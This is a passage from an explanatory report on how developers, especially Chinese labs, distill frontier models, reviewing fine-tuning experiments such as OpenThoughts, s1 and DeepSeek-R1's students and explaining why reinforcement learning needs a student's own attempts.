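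The shortage of computing power is severe. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, toured the main Chinese laboratories with Lambert and others in the spring. In *ChinAI Mood* (2026), Xu says most of them still ran on Nvidia chips bought before the controls tightened. Some gave three-fifths of their chips to research and a fifth each to pretraining and post-training. Kyle Chan told the House select committee in written testimony in April that limited capital also holds back Chinese startups. An API suits startups that are short of money because they pay for each request and need not commit to a large cluster.

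American developers of open models do something similar. Ai2 did not own enough chips to generate synthetic data for Olmo 3, so it used millions of hours of chip time on a government supercomputer and donated cloud credits.

A follower with API access still needs its own chips to train a student and to generate the student's attempts in RL, because the provider's chips run the provider's model, not the student. But if the follower buys its SFT data, it has more of its own chips free for RL. Part of what it then achieves with RL would depend indirectly on the teacher, which makes the contributions of distillation and RL hard to separate.

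### Weak data suppliers in China

After the tour, Xu described distillation in Interconnected as a way to fix a shortage of data. He found no Chinese equivalent of Scale, Surge or Mercor. One team told the visitors that it had tried domestic vendors, but their quality was so poor that using them was a waste of time. Lambert reported similar complaints in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. Researchers at the labs spend much of their time building RL environments, while ByteDance and Alibaba can use in-house labeling teams.

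Xu also thought the shortage explained why Anthropic had named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February. In Xu's view, these independent companies should need distillation more than Alibaba and Xiaomi, which can draw on data from their other businesses. Anthropic's September figures don't fit this explanation well, because Alibaba had by far the most exchanges and Xiaomi was also listed. Data from shopping or phones may be of little use for teaching a model to reason or write software.

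Chinese developers still have some access to Western suppliers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.AI, and that RL environments played a large part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They also report that Chinese investors are trying to set up cheaper domestic suppliers. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

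A researcher in Beijing told Shao about another route. American laboratories pay tens of millions of dollars for a specialized dataset that the vendor may not sell to anyone else for a time. Chinese laboratories wait two or three months for the exclusivity to end, then buy the same data for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. This is one researcher's secondhand account, but Barber and Denain's interviewees also described a premium of four to five times for exclusive data. If the practice is common, it would keep Chinese models a few months behind American ones, and good at the same things, even without distillation.

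### Reasons for doubt

Lambert and Millidge both have a stake in the technique. In *The distillation panic*, Lambert acknowledges that Ai2 distilled Olmo from a mix of open and closed models, and warns that hasty laws would hurt academics and small companies. Their experience makes them good sources on how post-training works, but less so on what DeepSeek or Moonshot did. Chinese companies publish detailed papers, but they have little reason to describe data obtained against a supplier's rules, and communications staff sat in on the visitors' meetings. Lambert told Shao that his biggest unknown was how far the companies evade API restrictions to obtain reasoning traces. In the same May interview, he judged Anthropic's evidence too small in scale to show mass theft. Anthropic's September count was more than ten times as large as the one he had assessed.

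The argument also depends on followers doing a lot of RL. Lambert is confident that Chinese laboratories have excellent RL systems, but Kourabi and Patel estimated in January that Alibaba's Qwen team used only around 5% as much computing power for post-training as for pretraining. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing laboratories tend to prefer SFT, because large-scale RL is hard to set up and adding examples to an SFT set is easy. Teacher text would matter more to a developer that relies on SFT. But a small share of computing power doesn't prove that RL contributes little, since Kourabi and Patel also put Google's share for Gemini 2.5 Pro at under 5%.

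Millidge's earlier writing can be used to argue for the other side. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) notes that Qwen3 performs vastly better than Llama 2 with practically the same architecture, and attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's data, much of it synthetic. Millidge based this on experience and gave no detailed evidence. If he is right, and Chinese developers get much of their best data from American models, distillation could account for a good deal of their progress. He would reply that they could get such data elsewhere. That may be so, but how well they would manage without distillation is a separate question from how much they have gained from it.

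Even a modest head start could matter, because weaker developers are not far behind. If the average gap is about seven months, saving three months would remove a small part of the work behind a frontier model but a large part of the gap. The investment firm Sequoia Capital similarly argues in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that distillation may supply a small share of a Chinese model's total ability but a meaningful share of its lead over American open models. There are signs of such an effect at Z.AI. Its next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation.

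### Where the two views part

Both sides accept that distillation is widespread, cheap and useful. They disagree, or leave the answer open, on five questions:

- What does a student learn from fine-tuning on a teacher's answers? Anthropic says the gains in reasoning carry over to subjects the teacher never covered. Lambert and Millidge describe a starting point that needs much more training.
- Can a developer borrow any part of RL? The student has to make its own attempts, but a teacher might grade them or help build the tasks.
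- Can teacher text replace much of pretraining? Millidge recommends adding it as early as the middle of pretraining, which is far from saying that it could replace trillions of tokens of ordinary text.
- How much of its progress does a developer keep after losing access? Xu expects a temporary setback, worst for the independent laboratories. If distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, as the US agencies say, they should fall steadily further behind.
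- How much of the narrowing between Chinese and American models did distillation cause? A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason. Lambert doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect in months.

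## What fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers transfers

The companies in the dispute have not published experiments showing what their largest models learned from a teacher's answers. But DeepSeek and several academic groups have fine-tuned smaller student models on other models' answers and reported the data and the scores.

### Building the dataset

The developer chooses questions, sends them to the teacher, saves its reasoning and answers, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The student can then answer more questions itself, and the developer can fine-tune it again on its correct answers.

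Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on these steps. They tried 62 sources of mathematics, coding and science questions, including web forums, textbooks and other models. For each source, they had DeepSeek's R1 answer 31,600 questions and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter student, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the answers. The student trained on the best source of coding questions scored 17 points higher on average than the one trained on the worst. Two good sources of coding questions worked better than a mix of sixteen, and selecting harder questions also helped. Lambert says finding the prompts is often the hardest part of the work today.

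A developer short of good questions can send each one to the teacher repeatedly. In the OpenThoughts experiments, training the student on a few questions with 16 answers each worked about as well as training it on many questions with one answer each.

Developers can then filter the teacher's answers by checking them against known solutions, running code against tests, or asking another model to judge them. Guha and colleagues could not show that filtering helped. They generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions and trained student models on half of them, chosen in different ways. Students averaged 41.6 points when the half was random and 40.0 when it contained answers that a GPT model had judged correct. In coding and science, too, no filter clearly beat training on everything.

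DeepSeek did filter its examples, and it used its own model as the teacher. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company sampled several solutions to each problem from a version of R1 that had completed a first round of RL, and kept only the correct ones. It also dropped traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. That left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, translation and other general tasks. It used the combined set to continue R1's own training and to fine-tune smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

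### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

The first wave of such student models came in early 2023, after Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers. Academics made Alpaca and Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA on text from OpenAI's models. Vicuna's makers said it reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

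On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall and coding, however, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Training on more ChatGPT text didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did. The crowd workers had been responding to style. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the best-trained student did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT contained a list 83% of the time, so the student had learned this habit almost completely. It had also learned to sound authoritative. Asked how one RL algorithm improves on another, it gave a wrong answer neatly organized into an introduction, a list of differences and a summary.

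The researchers also tried a much narrower dataset of 6,000 short factual questions and answers, which ChatGPT wrote to resemble those in Natural Questions, a test of knowledge found on Wikipedia. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% on that test before fine-tuning, 15% after training on the general conversations and 27% after training on the 6,000 questions. ChatGPT scored 31%. Imitation could improve a specific ability if the data focused on it, but a broad sample of ChatGPT's conversations mostly improved the style of the model's answers. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should work on better base models instead.

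### R1's smaller students

Two years later, DeepSeek's students did much better. DeepSeek gave them only supervised fine-tuning, with no RL. The table gives the share of problems each model solved on the first attempt. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, MATH-500 contains competition math problems of varying difficulty, and GPQA Diamond contains doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

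| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
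| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o (for comparison) | not published | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student came close to its teacher on all three tests. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's own assistant version of the same model scored 26.7% on AIME, 84.0% on MATH-500 and 49.0% on GPQA. Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's data therefore beat Alibaba's post-training by 46 points on AIME and 13 points on GPQA. RL alone on the same base model scored much lower.

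Smaller students kept less of the teacher's ability and lost it unevenly. The 1.5-billion-parameter student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did far worse on GPQA, a science test. The GPQA scores are less certain than the others. When Guha and colleagues retested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, they got 51% on AIME, near DeepSeek's figure, but only 33% on GPQA, where DeepSeek had reported 49%. Differences in how the two groups asked the questions and read the answers could explain the gap.

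These students did so much better than the imitators of 2023 partly because the teacher's text contained more to learn from. ChatGPT's replies gave conclusions and explanations. R1's examples average 5,355 tokens, and in the reasoning examples most of that text records the steps towards an answer, including trying an approach, checking a result, noticing a mistake and starting again. Since R1's traces were open, others could copy the method. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of such attempts, describes several groups that assembled their own mathematics and coding problems, added checked R1 traces and fine-tuned small models on them.

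The traces seem to matter more than the answers they lead to, since a student can learn to check its work even from a trace that ends in a wrong answer. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that only 53.6% of the solutions in their main training set were correct, but they kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process. Their student still improved greatly. This result fits the OpenThoughts experiments, where filtering did little.

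Checkable answers also let DeepSeek train a teacher that reasoned well, through RL on problems with known solutions, and let developers measure exactly whether a student had improved instead of asking crowd workers which answer they preferred. The results of 2023 and 2025 are less contradictory than they look, because Natural Questions tests whether a model knows a fact, while AIME needs little knowledge beyond secondary-school mathematics. A student can therefore improve a great deal at AIME by working more carefully.

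The students also started from better base models. The largest LLaMA model in the 2023 experiments had 13 billion parameters and answered a fifth of the Natural Questions test correctly. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the trillions of tokens used to pretrain newer models already include large amounts of reasoning, and that fine-tuning only activates an existing ability. Factors other than the base model's size matter too, since in DeepSeek's table the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student matches or nearly matches a Llama student more than twice as large.

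### A thousand examples or a million

If fine-tuning mainly activates an existing ability, a small dataset might be enough. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 examples from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and the model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Yet serious recipes use hundreds or thousands of times as much data. The table below combines figures from Muennighoff and colleagues with those from Guha and colleagues. All the students are versions of Qwen2.5, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

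| Student's parameters | Examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | none | – | 26.7% |
| 32 billion | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 50.0% |
| 32 billion | 59,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 53.3% |
| 32 billion | 17,000 | R1 | 63.3% |
| 32 billion | 800,000 | R1 | 72.6% |
| 7 billion | none | – | 15.0% |
| 7 billion | 17,000 | R1 | 14.3% |
| 7 billion | 114,000 | R1 | 29.3% |
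| 7 billion | 1 million | R1 | 60.7% |
| 7 billion | 1.2 million | QwQ-32B | 69.0% |

The two rows with 17,000 examples are the most useful comparison, because the company Bespoke Labs trained both students on the same kind of R1 data. The larger student more than doubled its score, while the smaller one gained nothing. Apparently a large base model only needs to be shown how to reason at length, but a small one has to learn much of that skill from the examples and needs many more of them. The later datasets for the small student also had better questions, so the number of examples doesn't explain all of its improvement. But when Guha and colleagues kept the recipe the same and varied the number of examples from 316 to 31,600, scores rose as examples were added.

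More data from the same teacher did little for the larger student. Trained on all 59,000 Gemini examples, it solved one more AIME problem than when trained on 1,000, a difference well within the margin of error. Gemini itself solved 60% of the problems, so the student had little left to gain from it. R1 solved almost 80%, and its students scored higher than Gemini's.

The developer also had to collect far more than 1,000 examples. The researchers gathered 59,029 questions and had Gemini answer all of them. They discarded badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. From these they chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favoring long reasoning traces. A student trained on 1,000 random well-formatted examples scored 36.7% on AIME, and one trained on 1,000 examples spread evenly over subjects, without regard to difficulty, scored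 26.7%, no better than before training.

Muennighoff and colleagues also presented their student as a model that gets better the longer it reasons. Adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop lengthened its reasoning and raised its AIME score to 56.7% before the effect leveled off. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, attributes most of the relationship to cutting the reasoning short, which lowered the score. Models that learn through RL to reason longer can exceed their earlier best scores. The 1,000 examples did improve the student's score from 26.7% to 50.0%, but they did not give it everything that R1 had gained from RL.

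Finally, a general assistant must do more than answer exam questions. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) aimed to build models that could also write software, call tools, follow detailed instructions, work with long documents and hold a conversation. They published their fine-tuning data, which contains 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, three-quarters of which concern mathematics or code, contain about 4.3 billion tokens. At the same average length, 1,000 examples would contain about 5 million. A set that small can change how a strong base model approaches problems, but it is too small to include examples of most of the tasks a commercial model must perform.

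### Choosing a teacher

The OpenThoughts experiments support Lambert's remark that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Guha and colleagues had three open-weight models answer the same questions and compared the students trained on their answers. With mathematics questions, the student of Alibaba's QwQ-32B averaged 44.2 points, R1's student 41.6 and the student of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus 30.6. The order was the same with coding questions. Yet R1 itself beats QwQ-32B on several of the tests, including by 8 points on GPQA and 23 on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the smallest of the three and produced the weakest students, so a developer can't simply pick a small teacher either.

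The result may depend on the student. Alibaba made both QwQ-32B and the 7-billion-parameter student, so their writing styles may have been more alike. Muennighoff and colleagues did get a better 32-billion-parameter student from the stronger teacher when they replaced Gemini's traces with R1's. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), titled after its main finding, compares large and small teachers, and long and short traces, for students from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. A strong model may skip steps that a small student needs, or reason in a way the student can't reliably follow.

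More recent work by Ishmam and Marino offers another explanation. They measured the perplexity of a frontier model's corrections for a small web-browsing agent. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to the words in a text. On average, the corrections had several times the perplexity of the agent's own text, and for the written reasoning the difference could be tenfold. The actions, such as which button to click, were much closer to what the agent would have produced. Since the fine-tuning loss is largest on the least probable tokens, the agent was trained mostly on the frontier model's wording. The tokens that named the correct action accounted for only a few percent of the loss.

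All the teachers in the OpenThoughts comparison date from early 2025. For the frontier models of 2026, the public evidence comes more from practitioners' experience than from controlled tests. According to Lambert, the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo have had great difficulty updating their recipes to use the strongest models, and a smaller model often works better. He suggests that open-weight models may be easier to distill because developers can modify and experiment with them. If so, a weaker developer could do much of its fine-tuning without Claude or GPT. But QwQ-32B won the OpenThoughts comparison by only a few points, with one small student, and a developer whose own model is already better than QwQ-32B would probably gain little from it.

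### Facts, mistakes and mannerisms

Fine-tuning improves a student's knowledge much less than its reasoning. Gudibande and colleagues see it as training a model to retrieve what it learned in pretraining. Their narrow experiment fits this view, since 6,000 short answers could not have contained most of the facts in the test. The student had probably learned many of them already, and fine-tuning taught it to state them briefly. The researchers warn that teaching new facts this way can do harm. If the teacher states a fact the student hasn't learned, the training still rewards the student for stating it, and the student learns to guess with confidence.

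The reasoning students have the same weakness. The final OpenThoughts model, also a 7-billion-parameter student, scored 69.0% on AIME 2024, up from 15.0% before fine-tuning. But its score fell from 12.7% to 10.2% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions in many fields. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it regards as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tests that rely heavily on factual recall. It also warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks and perform less well elsewhere. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) considers missing information as an explanation for the failures of small reasoning models in general. Rereading its work or trying another approach won't give a model a fact it never stored.

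A student also picks up habits that nobody set out to transfer. Some are useful, as when the 2023 students learned when ChatGPT would decline to answer and so produced less toxic text than their base models. Others are embarrassing, as when Chinese models tell users that they are Claude. Lambert explains these false claims as an ordinary effect of next-token training, in which groups of words that recur in the training text also recur in the student's output. He thinks the habit comes from Claude's reasoning traces and would be less likely to appear in a student trained only on Claude's answers.

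A model's claim to be Claude is weak evidence of how its developer trained it, because the model can also pick up the name from AI-written web pages in its pretraining data, such as those DeepSeek acknowledged. A developer can easily remove the habit by adding examples that tell the model what it is. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples included some of these, which it calls "self-cognition". A model that gives its own name correctly may therefore still have learned from Claude.

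### Subjects the data leaves out

The OpenThoughts experiments allow a direct test of Anthropic's claim that reasoning carries over between subjects. Guha and colleagues trained many of their students on questions from only one subject, then tested them on all three. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter student's average scores before fine-tuning and after training on 31,600 R1 answers.

| Training questions | Coding tests | Mathematics tests | Science tests |
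|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 46.3 | 29.3 |
| Coding only | 27.2 | 54.7 | 46.5 |
| Mathematics only | 14.9 | 64.8 | 46.7 |
| Science only | 9.0 | 54.5 | 49.7 |

Anthropic's claim holds for mathematics and science. Student models trained without science examples achieved most of the science gains of a student trained on science, and training on coding examples raised mathematics scores by 8 points. The science results may somewhat overstate the transfer, because one of the two tests, JEEBench, includes mathematics problems. On the other, GPQA, the student scored no better than guessing before training, so part of its improvement may come from learning to give its answer in a usable form.

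In coding, by contrast, only the students trained on coding questions improved. The others got worse, and the one trained on science declined the most. The reasoning habits evidently did not make up for a lack of programming practice. Gudibande and colleagues saw a similar decline in 2023 and attributed it to the difference between their training conversations and their tests.

This helps explain why a teacher is most valuable to a laboratory entering a field for which it has no data. In mathematics, a laboratory's own model already solves many hard problems, so the laboratory can sample solutions from it and keep the correct ones, as DeepSeek did. A teacher adds only the solutions the laboratory could not have produced itself. In a new field, such as research-level physics in Lambert's example, the laboratory's model may solve almost nothing, leaving no correct solutions to keep. Good data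 from other fields may not help either, as the coding scores show.

The first examples in a field can also bring the fastest improvement. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1,000 carefully chosen examples added 23 points on AIME. Gaining another 23 points took 800,000 examples and a stronger teacher.

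## Why reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

DeepSeek's smaller models learned to reason by imitating R1, but R1 itself learned through reinforcement learning (RL). A developer that wants its model to match or surpass the teacher model has to run RL itself, using its own model's attempts. The teacher can make RL easier to start and help set the tasks.

### One step of training

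Researchers call RL on tasks with checkable answers "RL with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. DeepSeek used an algorithm for it called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeek-R1* describes in detail. The student first writes a group of attempts at one question, 16 in DeepSeek's case. A program then scores them, and GRPO converts the scores into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

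Here r_i is the score of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's scores. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. A single success among 16 would have an advantage of +3.87, so rare successes count for more. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the mean and the student learns nothing from the group.

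The updated student then writes new attempts. R1-Zero, the version DeepSeek trained without example solutions, went through 10,400 such steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

### Why a teacher's attempts do not fit

RL tries to raise the student's average score. Write π(y) for the probability that the student writes attempt y, and r(y) for the attempt's score. The average score is the sum of π(y) r(y) over all possible attempts, and the change in parameters that raises it fastest is

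∇J = Σ_y π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

where ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes attempt y more likely. Nobody can add up every possible attempt. But because each term is weighted by π(y), the sum is an average over the student's own writing, and a developer can estimate it from a few samples. GRPO uses the advantage in place of r(y), mainly to make the estimate less noisy.

Suppose a teacher writes the attempts instead, with probabilities q(y). The same calculation now gives the sum of q(y) r(y) ∇log π(y), which is the update direction for supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions. This can help a great deal, but the student's own typical mistakes never appear in the data, so training cannot make them rarer. If the teacher solves the question in all 16 of 16 attempts, every advantage is zero.

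The standard correction multiplies each attempt's contribution by π(y)/q(y). GRPO already contains such a ratio. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and trained on them in 16 batches, so by the last batch the student differed slightly from the version that had written them. The ratio stays near 1 when the two versions are this similar, but it usually falls close to zero between different models, because the ratio for a whole attempt is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the student gives each token 1% less probability than the teacher did, the ratio for an attempt of 5,000 tokens is 0.99 to the power of 5,000, or about 10⁻²², and the corrected attempt has practically no effect. An outsider usually can't make the correction, since the APIs of closed reasoning models don't return the probabilities needed to compute q(y).

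Even developers that use no teacher face this mismatch. To keep their chips busy, they often have the student write new attempts while they are still training it on earlier ones, so the attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the student. Millidge counts the resulting bias among the serious engineering problems of RL.

### The first successes

If the student solves a task with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^16.

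| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with at least one success | Attempts needed per such group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 10% | 81% | 20 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 16 |

With 32 questions per step, a student that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts gets a useful group about every second step, while one that succeeds on 10% gets 26 in every step. If a cold start (a round of fine-tuning on example solutions) raises the student's success rate from 0.1% to 10%, the student gets about 51 times as many useful groups from the same number of attempts. Raising the rate from 10% to 50% adds less than a quarter more. At 10%, the student already produces enough successes of its own for RL to raise the rate further without a teacher.

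The reverse problem appears when the student succeeds on most attempts. At a success rate of 90%, nearly a fifth of the groups contain only successes, and the developer has to find harder tasks. The student may fail almost all of those at first. So the value of teacher data falls as the student learns one set of tasks but can rise again with the next.

A developer without a teacher can use more computing power to get the first successes. At a success rate of 0.1%, one correct solution takes 1,000 attempts on average. At 5,000 tokens each, that is 5 million tokens for a solution a capable teacher might write on its first try. Millidge says that getting this initial signal is rarely the real bottleneck. He seems to be right about competition mathematics. Before any RL, DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6% of AIME problems, and at that rate 93% of groups would contain a success if all the problems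 were equally hard. His claim is harder to accept in a field where the base model almost always fails.

### RL without a cold start

R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, close to the 79.8% that R1 reached with a cold start and further fine-tuning. Its reasoning traces grew longer although nobody had given it long examples, and words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. But it was a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese, its reasoning was hard to read, and it scored 46.6% on a test of following formatting instructions, against 83.3% for R1.

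DeepSeek added the cold start to R1 mainly to fix readability. The company says it took a few thousand correct solutions from R1-Zero, had people rewrite some in a more conversational style, and used its V3 model to rewrite the rest in the same way. Fine-tuning the base model on these examples alone gave an AIME score of 59.0%, and the first round of RL raised it to 74.0%. The cold start thus gave the model a much better starting point in mathematics, but after that round it was still slightly behind R1-Zero.

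The cold start may have saved computing power. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours to train ($202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price), and R1 took 41,000 ($82,000). But their training also differed in other ways, and R1's examples existed only because DeepSeek had already trained R1-Zero. A developer with an outside teacher is in a similar position to DeepSeek when it trained R1, except that somebody else has paid for the first model. The $202,000 for R1-Zero was small next to the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run.

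This worked because the base model was good. DeepSeek first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to become repetitive as their answers grew longer. It succeeded with models of 32 billion parameters and more. Size wasn't the only factor, since a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME after RL, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own assistant version.

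That smaller experiment also helps answer an objection to R1-Zero. V3's base model had read web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned something about reasoning from them. Alibaba released the 7-billion-parameter model in August 2024, before o1 existed, so that model could not have learned from o1's reasoning traces. Such a test is difficult to repeat now. Microsoft recently said it had trained a model to reason from scratch, but Millidge doubts that the company removed every reasoning trace from its data, because the internet is full of them.

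### RL and distillation on the same base model

DeepSeek also compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science, and another received only supervised fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples from R1's training. LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
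|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation alone | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The student trained by RL generated more than 5 million attempts but scored 26 points lower on AIME than the distilled student. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by RL alone need enormous computing power and may never match distilled ones.

This is strong evidence for the value of a teacher, but it applies best to small students. The examples came from a model 21 times as large, which had learned to reason through RL. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL alone to that larger model's base, and it beat the distilled 32-billion-parameter student on AIME. A laboratory with a strong, large base model would therefore lose much less by working without a teacher, and the companies that US agencies accuse have large base models. DeepSeek also expected that RL would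 substantially improve its distilled models, so a developer can use both methods.

RL may also do less harm than SFT to abilities outside the training data. In the OpenThoughts experiments, students fine-tuned on mathematics or science got worse at coding. The 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites controlled experiments in which RL on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than SFT did.

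### Does RL teach anything new?

A student whose success rate rises from 0.1% to 60% may have learned something, or it may now do reliably what it used to do by luck. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts at each problem. It used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 is roughly the share of problems the model can solve at all.

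They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 450 steps of RL | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL made the student much more accurate on the first attempt but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. With many attempts at each of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, the base model solved 23, while a version trained with RL solved 19, all of them among the 23. To rule out lucky guesses, researchers read the reasoning behind some of the rarest correct answers and found valid solutions for most of those problems.

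Distillation had a different effect from RL. The 7-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's data scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues concluded that a teacher can add solutions the base model would almost never find, while RL mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. However, the distillation result comes from a single student, and their RL runs were far shorter than DeepSeek's, which took 10,400 steps.

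*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared DeepSeek's distilled model with a student trained only on the teacher's answers to questions the base model could already solve. It concluded that a teacher widens the range of problems a student can solve by supplying new knowledge, not new patterns of reasoning. This finding would fit the suggestion by Muennighoff and colleagues that fine-tuning activates reasoning the base model already has. It fits less well with the drop in some students' scores on factual questions, unless most of the new knowledge is mathematical technique.

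*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed reply to Yue and colleagues. If a student solves a problem in one of eight attempts, it is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the student's solutions less varied, which can make it fail at other problems. Since most updates in ordinary RL go to problems like this, pass@256 can fall even while the student learns to solve new ones.

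Chen and colleagues then tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RL, but the student lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They also tried a method that concentrates on problems the student rarely or never solves. Under GRPO, the student learns nothing from a group of 16 failures, but this method gives each wrong attempt a score of −1, which makes the student less likely to repeat it. Pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three other benchmarks, the gain was 0.4 points or less.

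So there are some new successes, but not many in this setup. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that the base model lacks the ability, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

Other studies are more optimistic about RL. One, called ProRL, found that long training runs enabled models to solve problems that the base model had missed despite extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can combine small tasks it already performs into long solutions that were absent from the base model. But *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) considers it unclear how far RL can teach completely new skills, and cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, RL can succeed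 only if the base model already produces good answers often enough.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning are the ones where the model makes no correct attempt to reinforce. It proposes a curriculum, in which training on some tasks prepares the model for harder ones. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reconciles many of the findings by considering what the base model can already do. RL makes success more reliable on tasks the model already solves, and may bring out new behavior on tasks at the edge of its ability.

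The disagreement is partly one of degree. Softmax gives every token some probability, so no solution is impossible in principle for a base model, but in practice the student has to find one within the number of attempts its developer can run. A laboratory with many chips can start from a lower success rate, and a teacher's solutions let a laboratory with fewer chips work on the same problems. Yue and colleagues suggest starting RL from a distilled model, at least as a temporary measure. Their results support the American accusers on tasks where the student almost never succeeds, but R1-Zero shows how far RL can go without a teacher's solutions on tasks where the student sometimes succeeds.

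### What a follower still has to build

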